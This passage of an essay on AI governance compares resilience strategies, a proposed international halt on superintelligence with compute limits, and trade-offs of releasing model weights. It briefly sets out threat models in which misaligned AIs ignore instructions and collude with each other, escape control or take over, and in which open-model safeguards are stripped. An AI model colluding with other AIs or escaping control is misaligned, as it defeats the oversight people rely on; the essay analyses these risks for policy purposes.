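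The history of software security gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them well, partly because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But the transition was rough, and for a while teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on what an attacker needs besides information. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous requests whether or not the customer had help from an AI.

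Resilience depends on the fairly general claims that dangerous abilities spread and that several separate defences are safer than one. It also depends on the more specific claims that AI will go on helping defenders about as much as attackers, that no AI can become strong enough to defeat all the defences, and that governments will do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government has invested little in resilience so far and isn't known for the kind of cooperation it requires.

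*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It agrees with many of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor support, including incident reports, transparency and whistleblower protection, and describes the two as perhaps 75% allies. It disagrees with them about what happens if the AIs themselves are misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to use AI against attackers, but the AI Futures Project argues that if both sides' AIs are misaligned, the AIs might ignore their instructions and make a deal with each other. It compares this to espionage. Good passwords will stop ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to worry that its own staff work for the enemy.

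This objection is serious because it concerns whether the defences are independent. Suppose there are five, each with a 20% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about 0.03%. If they all rely on AIs with a 5% chance of sharing a hidden flaw that would disable every defence, that chance rises to just over 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this objection by warning against relying on a single model for many purposes. Using different models would help, unless present training methods produce the same flaw in all of them.

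The AI Futures Project also doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to a crisis. It suggests that governments that suddenly needed tighter sanctions on terrorist groups would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This seems right for any response that requires central control, but it applies less to measures such as hospitals keeping backups, which work without a government decision.

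The two groups also disagree about risks that might turn out not to exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research could show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project answers, as Alexander did, with the example of COVID-19. In early March 2020, Cowen described one camp that extrapolated from the growth in cases and another that expected the world not to change very fast. The best time to prepare had passed before anyone could have proved the first camp right.

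### A halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence. An online supplement to their book, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives example wording. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the same institute, develop a similar proposal in more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

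Both versions ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and accept monitoring, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would have ruled out many models that now look modest. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

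The United States and China would lead the agreement, since neither could achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If only these two countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

They would also restrict some research into AI methods, which they admit is normally a bad idea. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to about a third each year. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection, and would be less than one chip after three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps; by one estimate, the transformer design was worth about two years of average progress.

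Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once alignment researchers have a record of success lasting years, experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse and a single internationally monitored project. This makes the halt an adaptive plan too, but with a different default from the adaptive plan in the table. Developers stop until there is evidence of safety, rather than continuing until there is evidence of danger. The two plans could lead to much the same decisions when the evidence is clear, but they differ when it is missing or arrives late.

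The general claims behind the halt are that a misaligned AI far more capable than people could take control from them, that nobody can reliably tell in advance when a model will become dangerous, and that one developer anywhere could cause the disaster. The halt also depends on many specific facts. Advanced AI must keep needing thousands of specialised chips, the supply chain for those chips must stay concentrated, and the United States and China must agree and check each other's compliance. Scher and colleagues recognise that the political will is missing and that new methods may need less computation for training.

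Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and the draft treaty's notes credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which signed and later withdrew. If a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as the notes say, a treaty on superintelligence with a similar record would be a failure.

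Even a small yearly risk adds up over the decades a halt might last. If a secret project had a 1% chance of success each year, it would have about a 26% chance of success over 30 years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk from such a project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their main argument is that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Most people would surely agree, but this isn't enough to choose a plan, because every plan on offer, including the halt, may carry some chance of disaster.

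### Measures that help in one future and harm in another

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor think releasing weights is good for resilience if people stay in control of AI, but accept that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. The table shows their view of this and two other measures.

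| Measure | If people stay in control of AI | If an AI could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring developers to be more open about risks | Helps | Helps |
| Releasing model weights | Helps, by spreading power and giving defenders good tools | Harms, by putting the AI beyond anyone's reach |
| Limiting who can build powerful AI | Harms, by concentrating power and creating single points of failure | Helps, by leaving fewer developers to watch |

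The AI Futures Project disputes the last row. It argues that international treaties, or rules for the largest companies, could reduce both the concentration of power and the danger of misalignment. It also expects the big companies' AI to become dangerous long before freely available models do, so it doesn't propose banning open models while leaving those companies alone. So whether a limit helps or harms may depend on who it applies to as well as on what AI turns out to be like.

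Averaging over the possible futures doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the disputed probabilities. Suppose that releasing a model's weights gains 4 points in one future and loses 6 in the other. Someone who gives the first future a 70% chance gets an expected value of 1 and should release them, while someone who gives it 50% gets −1 and should not. They can't compromise by releasing half the weights, because nobody could run the model. Developers can instead look for an option with fewer drawbacks in the bad future. They could release only their weaker models, give outside researchers supervised access to the strongest ones, or wait until defenders have fixed the flaws that a model can find.

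Technical safeguards are less dependable. In the bad ending of "Plateau", the fictional company OmniAI publishes a powerful model with protection against harmful changes. A research group eventually breaks the protection, and unrestricted versions spread online. Governments later ban the publication of the largest models, but can't take back the copies people already have.

### Irreversible steps and open options

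When a step can't be undone, waiting may be better even if the step looks good on average. Suppose a company could release a model's weights now or a year from now, and during that year it will learn whether the release would be harmful. A harmless release is worth 4 points now and 3 after a year's delay, while a harmful one is worth −10. If there is an 80% chance that the release is harmless, releasing now has an expected value of 1.2. Waiting has an expected value of 2.4, because the company can cancel a harmful release.

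Releasing now is better than waiting only if the chance that release is harmless is above about 91%. People who put that chance at 50%, 70% and 90% should therefore all agree to wait. Finding a threshold like this is one of the more useful ways to plan without agreed probabilities. But waiting is better only because of what the company learns. If it learns nothing and releases the weights anyway after a year, the expected value falls to 0.4, less than if it had released them at the start.

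Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to governments. They advise against heavy regulation now, because nobody knows what the most powerful AI will be like and early rules often miss their target. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. But Winter and Bullock want governments to spend heavily on becoming able to regulate, by hiring experts, gathering information and preparing flexible legal powers. This takes years, so a government that starts when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

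Winter and Bullock would put almost no limit on that spending, because they think AI could be so important that even a policy with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth its cost. That seems too generous, since officials and politicians have limited attention and a wasteful programme can crowd out a better one. But their basic idea works well in many futures. If progress stalls, taxpayers lose some money. If alignment proves hard, the government already has people who understand the problem and the power to act. They also accept that preparation may stop being enough if very powerful AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing.

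In a note to the draft treaty, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against smaller steps that would leave research running but keep open the option of stopping it later. They argue that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues add that the option to stop gets weaker with time, because more chips spread to more places and governments may build secret facilities. If somebody trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments will have to control everyone who has a copy, as well as everyone who trains new models.

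Kolt and colleagues make the related point that, in complex systems, the case for strong action can weaken as evidence accumulates. Closing borders works best before a disease has spread widely, when the facts are least certain. Later, the facts are clearer but closing borders does less. If AI is similar, waiting for better evidence means losing the chance to act on it effectively; otherwise, waiting does little harm. Which is true depends partly on how fast AI progresses and how widely dangerous models spread, and forecasters have often been wrong about specific claims of this kind.

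Waiting to build AI can also do permanent harm. People will die of diseases it might have cured, and an agency set up to enforce a ban may not want to end it. Winter and Bullock warn that regulations are often harder to change than people expect. An expiry date is one way to act quickly without making a decision permanent. Under the draft treaty, the head of the new international agency could tighten the limits on training at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it.
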